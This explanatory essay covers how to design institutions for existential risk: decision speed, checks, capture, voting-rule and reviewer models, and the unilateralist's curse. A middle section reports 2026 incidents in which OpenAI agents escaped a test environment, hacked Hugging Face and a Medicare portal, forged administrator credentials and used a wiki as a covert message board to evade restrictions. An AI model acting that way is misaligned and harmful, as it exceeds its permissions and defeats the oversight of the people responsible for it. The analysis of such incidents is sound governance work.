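# Designing institutions to govern existential risk: decision speed, checks and resistance to capture

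## What is being compared, and by what criteria?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Apart from a very large asteroid or comet, there were probably no significant risks of this kind until the middle of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons came first, followed by the prospect of engineered pathogens and of artificial intelligence (AI) that people cannot control. Governments, scholars and campaigners have proposed several kinds of institution to govern these risks: emergency executives who can act alone, agencies that license dangerous work, citizens' assemblies (bodies of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and recommend or decide), official guardians for people not yet born, and authorities over the whole world. Such institutions have the longest record with nuclear weapons and pandemics, while the debate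 over which ones to create is now most active for AI.

Three criteria apply to each of these designs: how quickly the institution can decide, what stops it from deciding badly or misusing its power, and how well it resists capture by the interests it should govern.

### Risks that leave no second attempt

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can get over. A genocide is terminal for its victims but local. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be global, but Bostrom counts it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become.

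Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. It covers any risk of serious harm to people on a global scale, whether or not recovery is possible. Nobody has settled how serious the harm must be. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm philanthropy, sets the threshold at threats to the existence of at least a tenth of the Earth's population, according to the International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm*. The Black Death, which may have killed about a tenth of the people then alive, is roughly at that threshold, while the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent, is below it.

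The United States Congress wrote both terms into law in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. Bostrom's definition is wider and would also include a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow. The difference matters for institutional design because a body strong enough to stop every dangerous technology might also be strong enough to become that tyranny. Under the wider definition, its designers have to include that outcome among the risks they are trying to reduce.

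Even under the wider definition, it is not completely clear what counts as an existential catastrophe, as Greaves (2023) observed in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. One can define a catastrophe by how things actually turn out or by how the prospects looked at the time, and one can measure the loss in expected value or in potential. If a statute grants special powers against "existential" threats, whoever decides which threats qualify holds part of that power.

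The choice of institution matters more for existential risks than for others. People learned to manage car accidents, influenza and reactor meltdowns by living through them, but Bostrom argues that this method fails for existential risks because nobody could learn from the first error. People must act on foresight and bear the cost before they see any harm. He adds that institutions developed for other risks may not be reliable for these. The job can't be left to the market either, because safety from extinction is a global public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods.

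The choice of institution can greatly affect the chance of avoiding a final disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that one body lets a disaster through with a probability of 1 per cent a year, and a better body with a probability of 0.1 per cent. If the disasters are recoverable, the worse body will allow about one in a century, people will reform it afterwards, and the gap between the two designs will shrink. If the first disaster is final, there is no chance to reform. The probability of getting through the century is then about 37 per cent under the worse body (0.99 to the power of 100) and about 90 per cent under the better one. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because people also learn from near misses, but much of the outcome still depends on getting the design roughly right at the start.

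### Speed, checks and capture

Decision speed is the time from the first detectable sign of danger to an action that takes effect. A council that votes within an hour is therefore still slow if the warning took a month to reach it, or if nobody carries out the decision.

A check is any rule or body that can block, delay, review or reverse another body's decision. Examples are a court that can strike down an order and a rule that an order needs a second signature. An institution can take wasteful or harmful action against a danger that was not there (a false alarm) or fail to act against a real one (a missed alarm). Checks that can only block or delay help prevent false alarms but can make missed alarms more likely.

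Capture is a steady bias in a public body's decisions towards a special interest, often the one it oversees. The bias must be steady because one ruling in an industry's favour may be a mistake, or correct, whereas twenty years of doubtful rulings that all favour the same firms suggest capture. How well a body resists capture depends partly on who pays its experts and where they expect to work next.

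It is tempting to suppose that a quick body must be easy prey and that a body with plenty of checks must be safe. Neither follows. Imagine one official who can approve or refuse any experiment on dangerous viruses within a day, and who hopes that the laboratories will hire her when her term ends. Her decisions come fast and lean towards the laboratories. Now give the job to a commission on which five ministries must all agree before any safety rule becomes stricter. The laboratories need the ear of only one ministry, and the rules stay as they are. A sixth ministry would give them one more to try. (An interest that wanted something new from the commission would have a much harder time, since it would have to win over all five.)

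Abuse of power occurs when the people who hold an institution's authority use it for ends outside its mandate. It differs from capture, in which outsiders get the institution to serve their interests. A health minister who uses quarantine orders to lock up opposition leaders is abusing power, even if no lobby asked for it. A health agency is captured if it accepts a vaccine maker's thin data year after year because its staff have come to share the company's outlook, though perhaps nobody there has broken a law.

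The remedies differ accordingly. A court can annul the minister's order if it went beyond the mandate. It has much weaker grounds to act against the agency, since each decision lies within the agency's powers and only the pattern is wrong. The two problems can also occur together, as when an official who sells licences for bribes both serves an outside interest and misuses the office.

### Four kinds of decision

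Whether an institution is fast enough, or has enough checks, also depends on what it is deciding. Governing a catastrophic risk takes at least four kinds of decision, and they call for different institutions.

Bostrom recalls that before the first detonation of an atomic bomb, in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might "ignite" the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but nobody could take it for granted beforehand, and someone had to decide how small the chance must be for the test to go ahead. This decision about acceptable risk depended on values as much as on physics, and it concerned everyone who would bear the consequences. Outside wartime, there is often time to make such decisions slowly and with many people taking part.

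Voting is of little use for finding out whether the chance really was that small, because that is a question of detecting danger. Detection needs people who have the skill and access to find out, and no reason to keep quiet about what they find. It also has to happen often enough to keep up with the threat. The U.S. Code directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with senior officials from more than a dozen departments and agencies, and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Its examples of threats include supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. Technologies can change far more in ten years than supervolcanoes do, so a report on that cycle cannot be the only means of detection.

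Emergency actions, such as closing airports or cutting the power to a data centre, have to happen within days or hours, so few people can take part. Any wide consultation has to take place earlier, when legislators set out who may do what. Reviewing the action afterwards can take months. The reviewers should not be the people who acted, and they need the records and the authority to reverse measures that are still in force.

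An inquiry can follow a false alarm, a near miss or a successful response, but never an extinction. The records will therefore include needless shutdowns but no case in which failing to shut something down caused extinction. Officials who learn only from these records will become too reluctant to act. One reason to separate the job of setting acceptable risk from the job of reviewing emergencies is that a reviewer who has just investigated an expensive false alarm is badly placed to judge how many false alarms are worth accepting.

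### The New Shape Prize

The New Shape Prize, which the Global Challenges Foundation ran from 2016 to 2018, was one attempt to write criteria down and judge whole designs by them. The investor László Szombatfalvy had founded the organisation in 2012. In its launch statement, the Global Challenges Foundation (2016) offered $5 million for new models of global cooperation, on the premise that the system which grew up after the Second World War could no longer deal with risks that cross borders. It wanted decision-making structures that would produce solutions, rather than solutions to single problems.

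AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017* reprints the prize's call for entries, which gave entrants 5,500 words to describe a model and another 2,750 to argue that it met seven criteria. It lists the criteria in full, and the table compares them with speed, checks and resistance to capture.

| Criterion | What a model had to offer | Nearest of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Core values | Decisions that serve the good of all humankind and respect the equal value of all people | None |
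| Decision-making capacity | Decisions without crippling delays | Speed |
| Effectiveness | Means to ensure that decisions take effect | Speed |
| Resources and financing | Enough people and money, with an equitable way of paying | None |
| General security | Protection from attack, and ways to keep disputes from becoming wars | None |
| Flexibility | Room to revise the model's own structure | None |
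| Accountability and transparency | Open decision-making, and mechanisms that can annul acts beyond the mandate or step in when decision-makers fail | Checks |

The call assigned no points or weights to the seven criteria. The organisers accepted that meeting one criterion might make another harder to meet, and promised to judge entrants on how well they handled such trade-offs.

The list of criteria includes speed and checks but does not name capture. The seventh criterion explicitly covers abuse of power, but its main remedy is to annul decisions that exceed the mandate, which would not affect a captured body that stayed within its powers. The requirement that decisions serve all humankind comes closer, but it states an aim without requiring any particular defence against capture. This is a little surprising, because the International Environment Forum reports that one panel at the competition's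 closing forum complained that business now ran the world through lobbying, and wanted corporate money out of politics.

The prize drew 2,702 entries from 122 countries. Regional panels reviewed the entries, a global panel chose the semifinalists, and fourteen finalists presented their models to a jury of eight in Stockholm in May 2018. Three won $600,000 each. Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, summarised the winning models and noted that the $1.8 million total was well short of the $5 million first announced. Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Lyon Dahl and Maja Groff proposed a revised United Nations Charter with a directly elected General Assembly, a second chamber for civil society and a standing UN army. Natalie Samarasinghe proposed opening decision-making bodies across the UN to businesses, non-governmental organisations and young people's representatives.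 Soushiant Zanganehpour proposed using AI and other technologies to decentralise global governance and let many more people deliberate.

A standing army could carry out decisions quickly, but somebody would have to keep its commanders within their mandate. Giving businesses seats on a UN body might improve the information it receives, but it would also let interests that the body may need to regulate take part in its decisions. Mass deliberation gives a lobby more people to persuade, but it probably takes longer.

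The jury's choice is weak evidence that these were the best designs, because nobody could run fourteen world orders and compare the results. In *Rise of the Prize*, a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Evanoff argued that judging an essay contest is necessarily subjective and can often misallocate the awards. He also discussed the Ansari XPRIZE, which paid $10 million for a private spacecraft able to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, a result anyone could check.

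Robert Whitfield, chair of trustees at the One World Trust, admired the competition but thought its question incomplete. The organisers had named climate change and other environmental damage, political violence (including weapons of mass destruction), extreme poverty and population growth. Whitfield objected that they had left out some of the most devastating risks, the new existential risks of the twenty-first century, whether caused by malice or error.

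Whitfield's objection is only partly right, because the call asked for a general model and required entrants to explain how it would manage emerging risks as well as current ones. The Global Challenges Foundation's *New Shape Prize Library* lists a "World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks" among the shortlisted entries, so at least one entrant read the question broadly and was shortlisted. Whitfield still has a point, because the problems an organiser names affect what the criteria mean. A delay that is tolerable in responding to population growth, which unfolds over decades, could be crippling in responding to an engineered virus. Similarly, flexibility is an excellent safeguard when a poverty programme disappoints, but it helps much less when the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again.

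After the awards, the foundation set up five international working groups in June 2018 to refine the proposals, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *The New Shape Process (NSP)* (2018).

### Legitimacy, competence and durability

A designer would want at least three things besides speed, checks and resistance to capture. One is legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that an institution has the right to decide. It was almost an entry condition for the prize, since a model had to be acceptable to major states and win a significant measure of civic acceptance. Whitfield quotes a passage that ruled out plans requiring every state to become a democracy. Legitimacy matters most where an institution cannot compel anyone. A world authority without its own forces depends on states to carry out its orders, and a citizens' assembly that can only recommend depends on politicians and the public taking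 it seriously. Legitimacy also affects speed, because an order has no effect while everyone ignores it.

Competence is the ability to get the answer right. A body can be quick, independent and subject to checks, and still misread the evidence. This risk is greatest in detection and in regulating fields that change quickly, such as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Seeking competence can also reduce independence. If most of the people who understand a technology work for the companies that make it, a regulator has to recruit from those companies or do without that expertise.

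Durability is the capacity to outlast the people who set an institution up. Some existential risks will persist for generations, but if the next government can abolish a guardian for future people, the protection it gives them is secure for only one term of office. Durability is worth having only in an institution that works, because it makes the damage done by a captured or abusive one harder to undo. This is the argument for sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless legislators renew it.

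## How fast does a decision have to be?

Suppose a city closes its markets twelve days after the first detectable case of a new disease. Doctors took ten days to recognise that the disease was new. Their report took another day to reach the health ministry, advisers debated it for twelve hours, the minister took two hours to sign the order, and the police needed ten hours to carry it out.

A decision has five stages: detection, reporting, deliberation, authorisation (someone with the power to act gives the order) and execution. When they follow one another, the total delay is their sum, so shortening the longest stage can save the most time. In this example, the markets would have closed two hours sooner if the minister had signed at once, but five days sooner if the doctors had needed only five days. An emergency power, which lets an official act without the usual checks during a crisis,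 can shorten only deliberation and authorisation, which took up 14 of the 288 hours here.

The stages can also overlap. The minister could have closed the markets for two days while the advisers were still debating, because markets are easy to reopen.

### Doubling times and deadlines

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the harm grows. If the harm doubles every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies it by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of three days, deciding on day 11 instead of day 2 allows three more doublings, so the harm is eight times larger. If the harm doubled every thirty days, the same nine days would add only about 23 per cent. A day's delay has the same effect at any stage. In the imaginary city, where the doubling time is also three days, recognising the disease five days sooner would cut the harm by about two-thirds, while an instant signature would cut it by about 2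 per cent.

Officials seldom know the doubling time at the start of an outbreak. A nine-day delay multiplies the harm by about 23 if *d* is two days and by about 5 if it is four, and the first few cases may fit either doubling time. The formula overstates the harm from very long delays, because an outbreak slows as people become immune or stay at home.

Some dangers have a deadline instead of a doubling time. Until a missile lands, waiting may do little harm and may reveal that the warning was false. After it lands, some options are gone. The times below are approximate.

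| Danger | Time available | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reported missile attack | Minutes | Flight time (about half an hour between continents, less from a nearby submarine), minus the time needed to detect and confirm the launch |
| Outbreak of disease | Days | How quickly cases double |
| AI incident | Hours to weeks | How quickly the system gains access to other systems, and how long it goes unnoticed |
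| Slow risks, such as climate change | Years | How quickly the damage builds up, and how long it takes to replace power stations or negotiate treaties |

A parliament cannot convene within a missile's flight time, which is one reason the United States lets its president order a nuclear launch alone. An outbreak leaves time for a committee of experts to meet, as one does before the World Health Organization declares an international emergency. Slow risks allow time for elections and treaties, although governments can use up that time by postponing the decision. The time available to respond to AI incidents varies widely, and two cases from 2026 help to explain why.

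### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were looking for material to help them pass. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

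Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

An alarm alerted OpenAI to the agents' activity inside its own network at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, almost eight days after the first command. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the attack. The two companies then realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

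Detection took about 188 hours from the first command, and the first effective action came five and a half hours after the alert. Even in that shorter time, the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Execution also took days to complete. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, then found another version and shut that down on 29 July.

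The relative length of the stages changes if the clock starts at the first detectable sign of danger. By around 26 May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity brought down a server on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took it offline on 5 July, the tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

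By this count, 22 days passed between the alert of 27 June and the action that stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same point in its headline, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June the failure was in deliberation, since staff had the evidence but misjudged it. Internal reporting also failed, because investigators knew about the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its existence or importance in early July.

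A lack of authority seems to have mattered less. Staff took a server offline within a day on 5 July and stopped the tests within hours on 19 July, so someone had the power to act. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides whether to pause activity and isolate systems in such incidents, so it may not have been clear who that was.

Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. The company commissioned a review from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the advice of 27 June and the response of 19 July.

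### The Medicare portal

The second case did much less damage and took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

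In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to assemble a timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The team found it only through a review of billions of past agent runs, which the company started after the attack on Hugging Face.

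OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public two days later.

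Word of the break-in therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Detection took up to 54 of those days, OpenAI's checking and reporting at least 29, and the Australian government's internal reporting nine. The documents don't show that a lack of emergency powers caused any of the delay. Even with unlimited power, Albanese could not have acted before anyone in his government knew about the incident, and the agency's staff were already securing their systems on 14 September, before his office had heard of the problem.

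The missing authority was the power to make OpenAI disclose the incident. No American law required the company to disclose incidents of this kind, as Fortune (2026) noted in September. Fortune also reported that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet found the incident.

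A reporting deadline is also less useful if outsiders can't tell when a company has missed it. In another incident, from May, OpenAI's agents made 15,000 edits to a German wiki, which they used as a message board for getting around restrictions. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reports that OpenAI knew about this but had not disclosed it, and that two outside researchers found the edits by searching the internet. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it received it.

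In both incidents, a quicker chain of command would have saved far less time than better monitoring, better judgement of the early warnings and prompt disclosure. But these are only two incidents, both at one company, and neither came close to a global catastrophe. In a faster emergency, the hours spent on authorisation could matter much more.

### The pacing problem

The lack of a duty to disclose is an example of the pacing problem, the tendency of law to lag behind the technology it governs. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) describes it as a gap between technical development that accelerates exponentially and oversight that advances linearly. The paper credits the idea to David Collingridge's work of 1980 and to Gary Marchant and colleagues (2011). Collingridge presented it as a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course but hard to foresee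 the effects. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing course is expensive.

The contrast between exponential and linear growth is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. The preprint is also unreliable on the Hugging Face incident. It attributes the incident to exposed credentials and the distribution of unverified models, and does not mention agents escaping from a test. But the lag is real in Australia, where the government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the agent entered the portal.

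This lag is separate from the five stages of a decision, which cover the time officials take to use powers they already have. The pacing problem concerns the time legislators take to create those powers. A country can have excellent emergency responders but no law requiring anyone to call them. The dilemma is harsher for existential risks than in Collingridge's version, because they leave no chance to try again.

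### Delay as a safeguard

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that compulsory waiting times are especially effective against highly intelligent AI systems. For example, a rule could require an agent to get human approval before it can control a power grid. Luuk calls such points institutional chokepoints.

The argument rests partly on a simulation in which agents gain capabilities by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents are better at choosing what to test, but every agent needs the same time to run a given test. A superintelligent agent picks the best available hypothesis 90 per cent of the time and a regular agent does so 10 per cent of the time; otherwise, both choose at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses is productive, an agent that picks the best one with probability β makes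 a productive choice with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. The superintelligent agent is therefore at most nine times (0.9/0.1) as likely to make a productive choice, and the ratio approaches nine only when productive hypotheses are rare.

In a purely digital setting, where tests are quick, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the regular one. Luuk then added a long authorisation delay to 10 of the 100 hypotheses that could yield progress, and the advantage fell to 2.8 times. The ratio shrinks when both agents have to wait the same extra time. For example, if one agent needs 10 days and another needs 86, the ratio is 8.6. If both must also wait 32 days for approvals, they need 42 and 118 days, and the ratio falls to 2.8.

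The faster agent in this example is still 76 days ahead, so the smaller ratio does not protect anyone by itself. The approvals give people 32 more days to notice that something is wrong and intervene, but those days help little if nobody is watching. At OpenAI, people saw warning signs weeks before the break-in and let the tests continue.

Luuk's simulation also assumes that agents wait for permission, but OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and gave themselves access. Luuk concedes that chokepoints fail if an agent gets round them before anyone can respond, for example by changing cloud systems with the right credentials, which is very close to what OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. Luuk proposes putting some of the chokepoints outside the software, for instance by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people. That seems sensible for a few critical actions, but much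 of an agent's commercial value comes from being able to act without approval.

The simulation also leaves out competition between developers, as Luuk acknowledges, so no agent loses ground by waiting. In practice, a company that accepts a month's delay for each new permission may fall behind one that does not, which would give it a reason to weaken its own rules. The simulation also does not model any deployed system, so its figure of 2.8 is not a forecast.

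The general idea survives these objections if the delay applies to starting something dangerous and not to stopping it. If an agent must wait a week for new permissions, its users lose a week of its usefulness. But if responders must wait a week before they may shut down an agent whose harm doubles every three days, that harm becomes about five times larger. An institution can therefore be slow to grant permission and quick to withdraw it. Some decisions, though, start one danger in order to stop another. Releasing a barely tested vaccine during an epidemic would do this, and any delay meant to guard against the vaccine's risks would give the epidemic more time to grow.

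## What do checks prevent, and what delay do they add?

Requiring one more person to agree to a decision usually makes a bad decision less likely, but a good one takes longer and may never be made. How many people should have to agree depends on how often people make mistakes and how much harm a bad decision or a delay would do.

### The cost of agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which side of later votes she will be on, in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. She expects both external costs, which are the harm that other people's decisions do to her, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort she spends reaching agreement.

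External costs are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock describe a town where any resident can order street repairs and all taxpayers share the bill, so the town spends far too much on streets. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity, because each member can refuse anything that would hurt them.

Decision-making costs rise as more members must agree, slowly at first. While the group needs only some of its members to agree, it can replace one who asks for too much with another. Close to unanimity, nobody is replaceable, and each member can hold out for a larger share of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that people fail to reach, and think the total cost might approach infinity in a large group. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they accept that dictatorship would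 be the most efficient rule if these were the only costs.

The best rule minimises the sum of external and decision-making costs. A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows how the best rule changes as these costs change. Let *x* be the share of the group that must agree, *a*(1 − *x*) the external costs and *b*/(1 − *x*) the decision-making costs. The total is lowest when 1 − *x* = √(*b*/*a*). If *a* is 100 and *b* is 4, the best rule requires 80 per cent to agree. If an emergency quadruples decision-making costs, the best share falls to 60 per cent. If a bad decision would instead do four times as much harm, the best share rises to 90 per cent.

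Existential risks can increase both the harm from a bad decision and the harm from delay, so no single voting threshold suits every decision about them. Buchanan and Tullock also expected a society to need several voting rules. They thought people would want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their rights or property, and they found nothing special about a simple majority.

Their argument holds only if people are unsure of their future interests. An AI company choosing the voting rule Congress should use for AI safety already knows which side it will be on. Unanimity also protects only those who have a vote. A decision that every voter supports can still harm people in other countries and people not yet born.

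### Three fallible reviewers

Even people who want the same thing make mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure combines the errors of members who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one of several units can approve it alone. A hierarchy therefore lets through fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees, which can require any number of approvals between one and all.

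Suppose three reviewers examine a project independently. Each has a 0.7 probability of spotting a real danger and a 0.1 probability of raising a false alarm about a safe project. The last two columns are based on a hypothetical 10,000 projects, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Alarms needed to stop a project | Dangerous projects stopped | Safe projects stopped | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
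| Any one | 97.3% | 27.1% | 3 | 2,683 |
| Two (a majority) | 78.4% | 2.8% | 22 | 277 |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% | 66 | 10 |

In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the top row is a hierarchy, because a project needs three approvals, and the bottom row is a polyarchy, because one approval is enough. The percentages come from multiplying probabilities. For example, the probability that all three reviewers miss a danger is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

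Letting any one reviewer stop a project leads to about 19 fewer missed alarms and about 2,406 more false alarms than majority rule. Letting any one reviewer stop a project is the better rule if a missed alarm does more than about 127 times as much harm as a false one.

That threshold can also be derived directly from the odds that a project is dangerous. The two rules give different results only when exactly one reviewer objects. Before the review, those odds are 1 to 99. The objection multiplies them by 7 (0.7/0.1), and each of the two approvals divides them by 3 (0.9/0.3). The odds are then about 1 to 127, so stopping the project is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous project does at least 127 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

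By the same reasoning, majority rule beats unanimity once a missed alarm does about 6 times as much harm as a false one. Above about 2,700 times, it is better to stop even a project that all three reviewers have approved, which amounts to a ban. These thresholds assume that 1 per cent of projects are dangerous. If only one in a million were, even the any-one rule would beat majority rule only above a ratio of about 1.3 million. So although extinction is vastly worse than a cancelled project, that alone does not justify banning everything with a possible link to extinction. The case for a ban also depends heavily on how common the danger is, and nobody has a good estimate of that for new technologies.

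More reviewers can reduce both kinds of error. A panel of five in which any two reviewers can stop a project stops 96.9 per cent of dangerous projects and only 8.1 per cent of safe ones. That is almost the same protection as the any-one rule with three reviewers, with less than a third of the false alarms. But it requires two more reviews of every project, and Sah and Stiglitz weigh such costs against the gain in accuracy. Sah (1991) cites a theorem that a completely reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, but notes that this takes infinitely many parts, and therefore infinite cost.

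### How long the reviews take

Suppose that each review takes two days on average, and that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that a review which has already lasted a week has the same expected time left as one that has just begun. Three reviews in sequence take six days on average. If the reviewers start together, all three finish in about 3.7 days on average: the first takes two-thirds of a day, the second finishes a day later, and the third two days after that.

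If any one of the three reviewers can stop a project, approval has to wait for all of them, but stopping it only has to wait for the first objection. When at least one reviewer spots a danger, that objection arrives after about 26 hours on average. Majority rule requires a second objection, which arrives after about 58 hours. If all three must object, the project continues for about 89 hours. The any-one rule is therefore the quickest at stopping projects and the least likely to miss a danger.

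Average review times understate the harm that slow reviews cause. If harm doubles every three days, a fixed delay of six days multiplies it by four. Three reviews in sequence that vary in length but take six days in total on average multiply it by about 6.4 on average, because long delays add more harm than short ones prevent. Running the reviews in parallel reduces the figure to about 2.9, and an agency may be able to do this even if it cannot afford better reviewers.

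### Hard to start, easy to stop

In the table, a false alarm ends a safe project, but officials can often lift a pause. Suppose one objection suspends a project, and a fresh panel of three must then approve it unanimously before it can resume. The project stays stopped if someone on each panel objects. The probability of that is 0.973 × 0.973, or 94.7 per cent, for a dangerous project and 0.271 × 0.271, or 7.3 per cent, for a safe one. Out of every 1,000 projects of each kind, the second panel lets 198 safe ones and 26 dangerous ones resume.

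A second panel is useful only if the decision can still be changed. Reviewers can lift a mistaken suspension of an experiment the following week, but no later review can undo the release of a deadly virus. This is a reason to require several people to agree before something dangerous starts or resumes, while letting one person stop it. The argument applies when pausing does little harm, starting may do irreversible harm, and the second panel does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

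The conditions fail when stopping is dangerous. Cutting the power to a reactor's cooling pumps could cause the accident the operator feared. Shutting down an AI system that balances an electricity grid could black out hospitals, and suspending a vaccination campaign on a doubtful report of side effects would leave people exposed to the disease. In such cases a false alarm may do nearly as much harm as a missed one. With the three reviewers above, requiring all three to object is better than majority rule whenever a missed alarm does less than 6 times as much harm as a false one.

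A sensible rule is to require more signatures for whichever action is harder to undo. Engineers can also prepare in advance to make stopping a system safer, for example by keeping human operators ready to take over the grid. This preparation matters more as people come to depend on the system, as in Collingridge's dilemma.

### The unilateralist's curse

Many dangerous actions need nobody's permission, so the most optimistic member of a well-meaning group can decide for everyone. For example, scientists trying to make an HIV vaccine might accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Even if most of them thought that publishing the discovery was too risky, one who disagreed could mention it at a conference.

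If several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each relies on a personal estimate of its value, someone will take it more often than is best for everyone. This happens because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates is likely to be too high. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

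The working paper that preceded it, by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), gives a simple model. An action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people estimates it as *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one person judges a harmful action correctly with probability *F*(−*V*), so the probability that at least one person gets it wrong is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, one person would make the mistake 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one person makes it is just under 50 per cent with four people, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty.

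In one of the paper's imaginary cases, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles, and nineteen decide against it. One of its real cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

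Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence first, although this may be impossible if the evidence itself is dangerous. They could ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, this means four people should each act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Or they could leave the decision to one member of the group or to an existing institution. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though it would not correct that person's own errors.

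The curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only if every signatory ratifies it. If an action has a true value of +1 and any of five people can veto it, at least one will wrongly do so 58 per cent of the time. The three reviewers stop 27.1 per cent of safe projects for the same reason. A single veto is therefore worth having only where missed alarms do much more harm than false ones, or where someone can quickly reconsider the veto.

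An online critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a reasonable objection to conformity as a general habit, since whistleblowers and dissident scientists often act against their colleagues' judgement and many have turned out to be right. The objection is weaker for actions that could cause human extinction, because no historical record can include such an event. A rule limited to a short list of irreversible actions would prevent most of the danger and leave dissidents free to act in almost all other cases.

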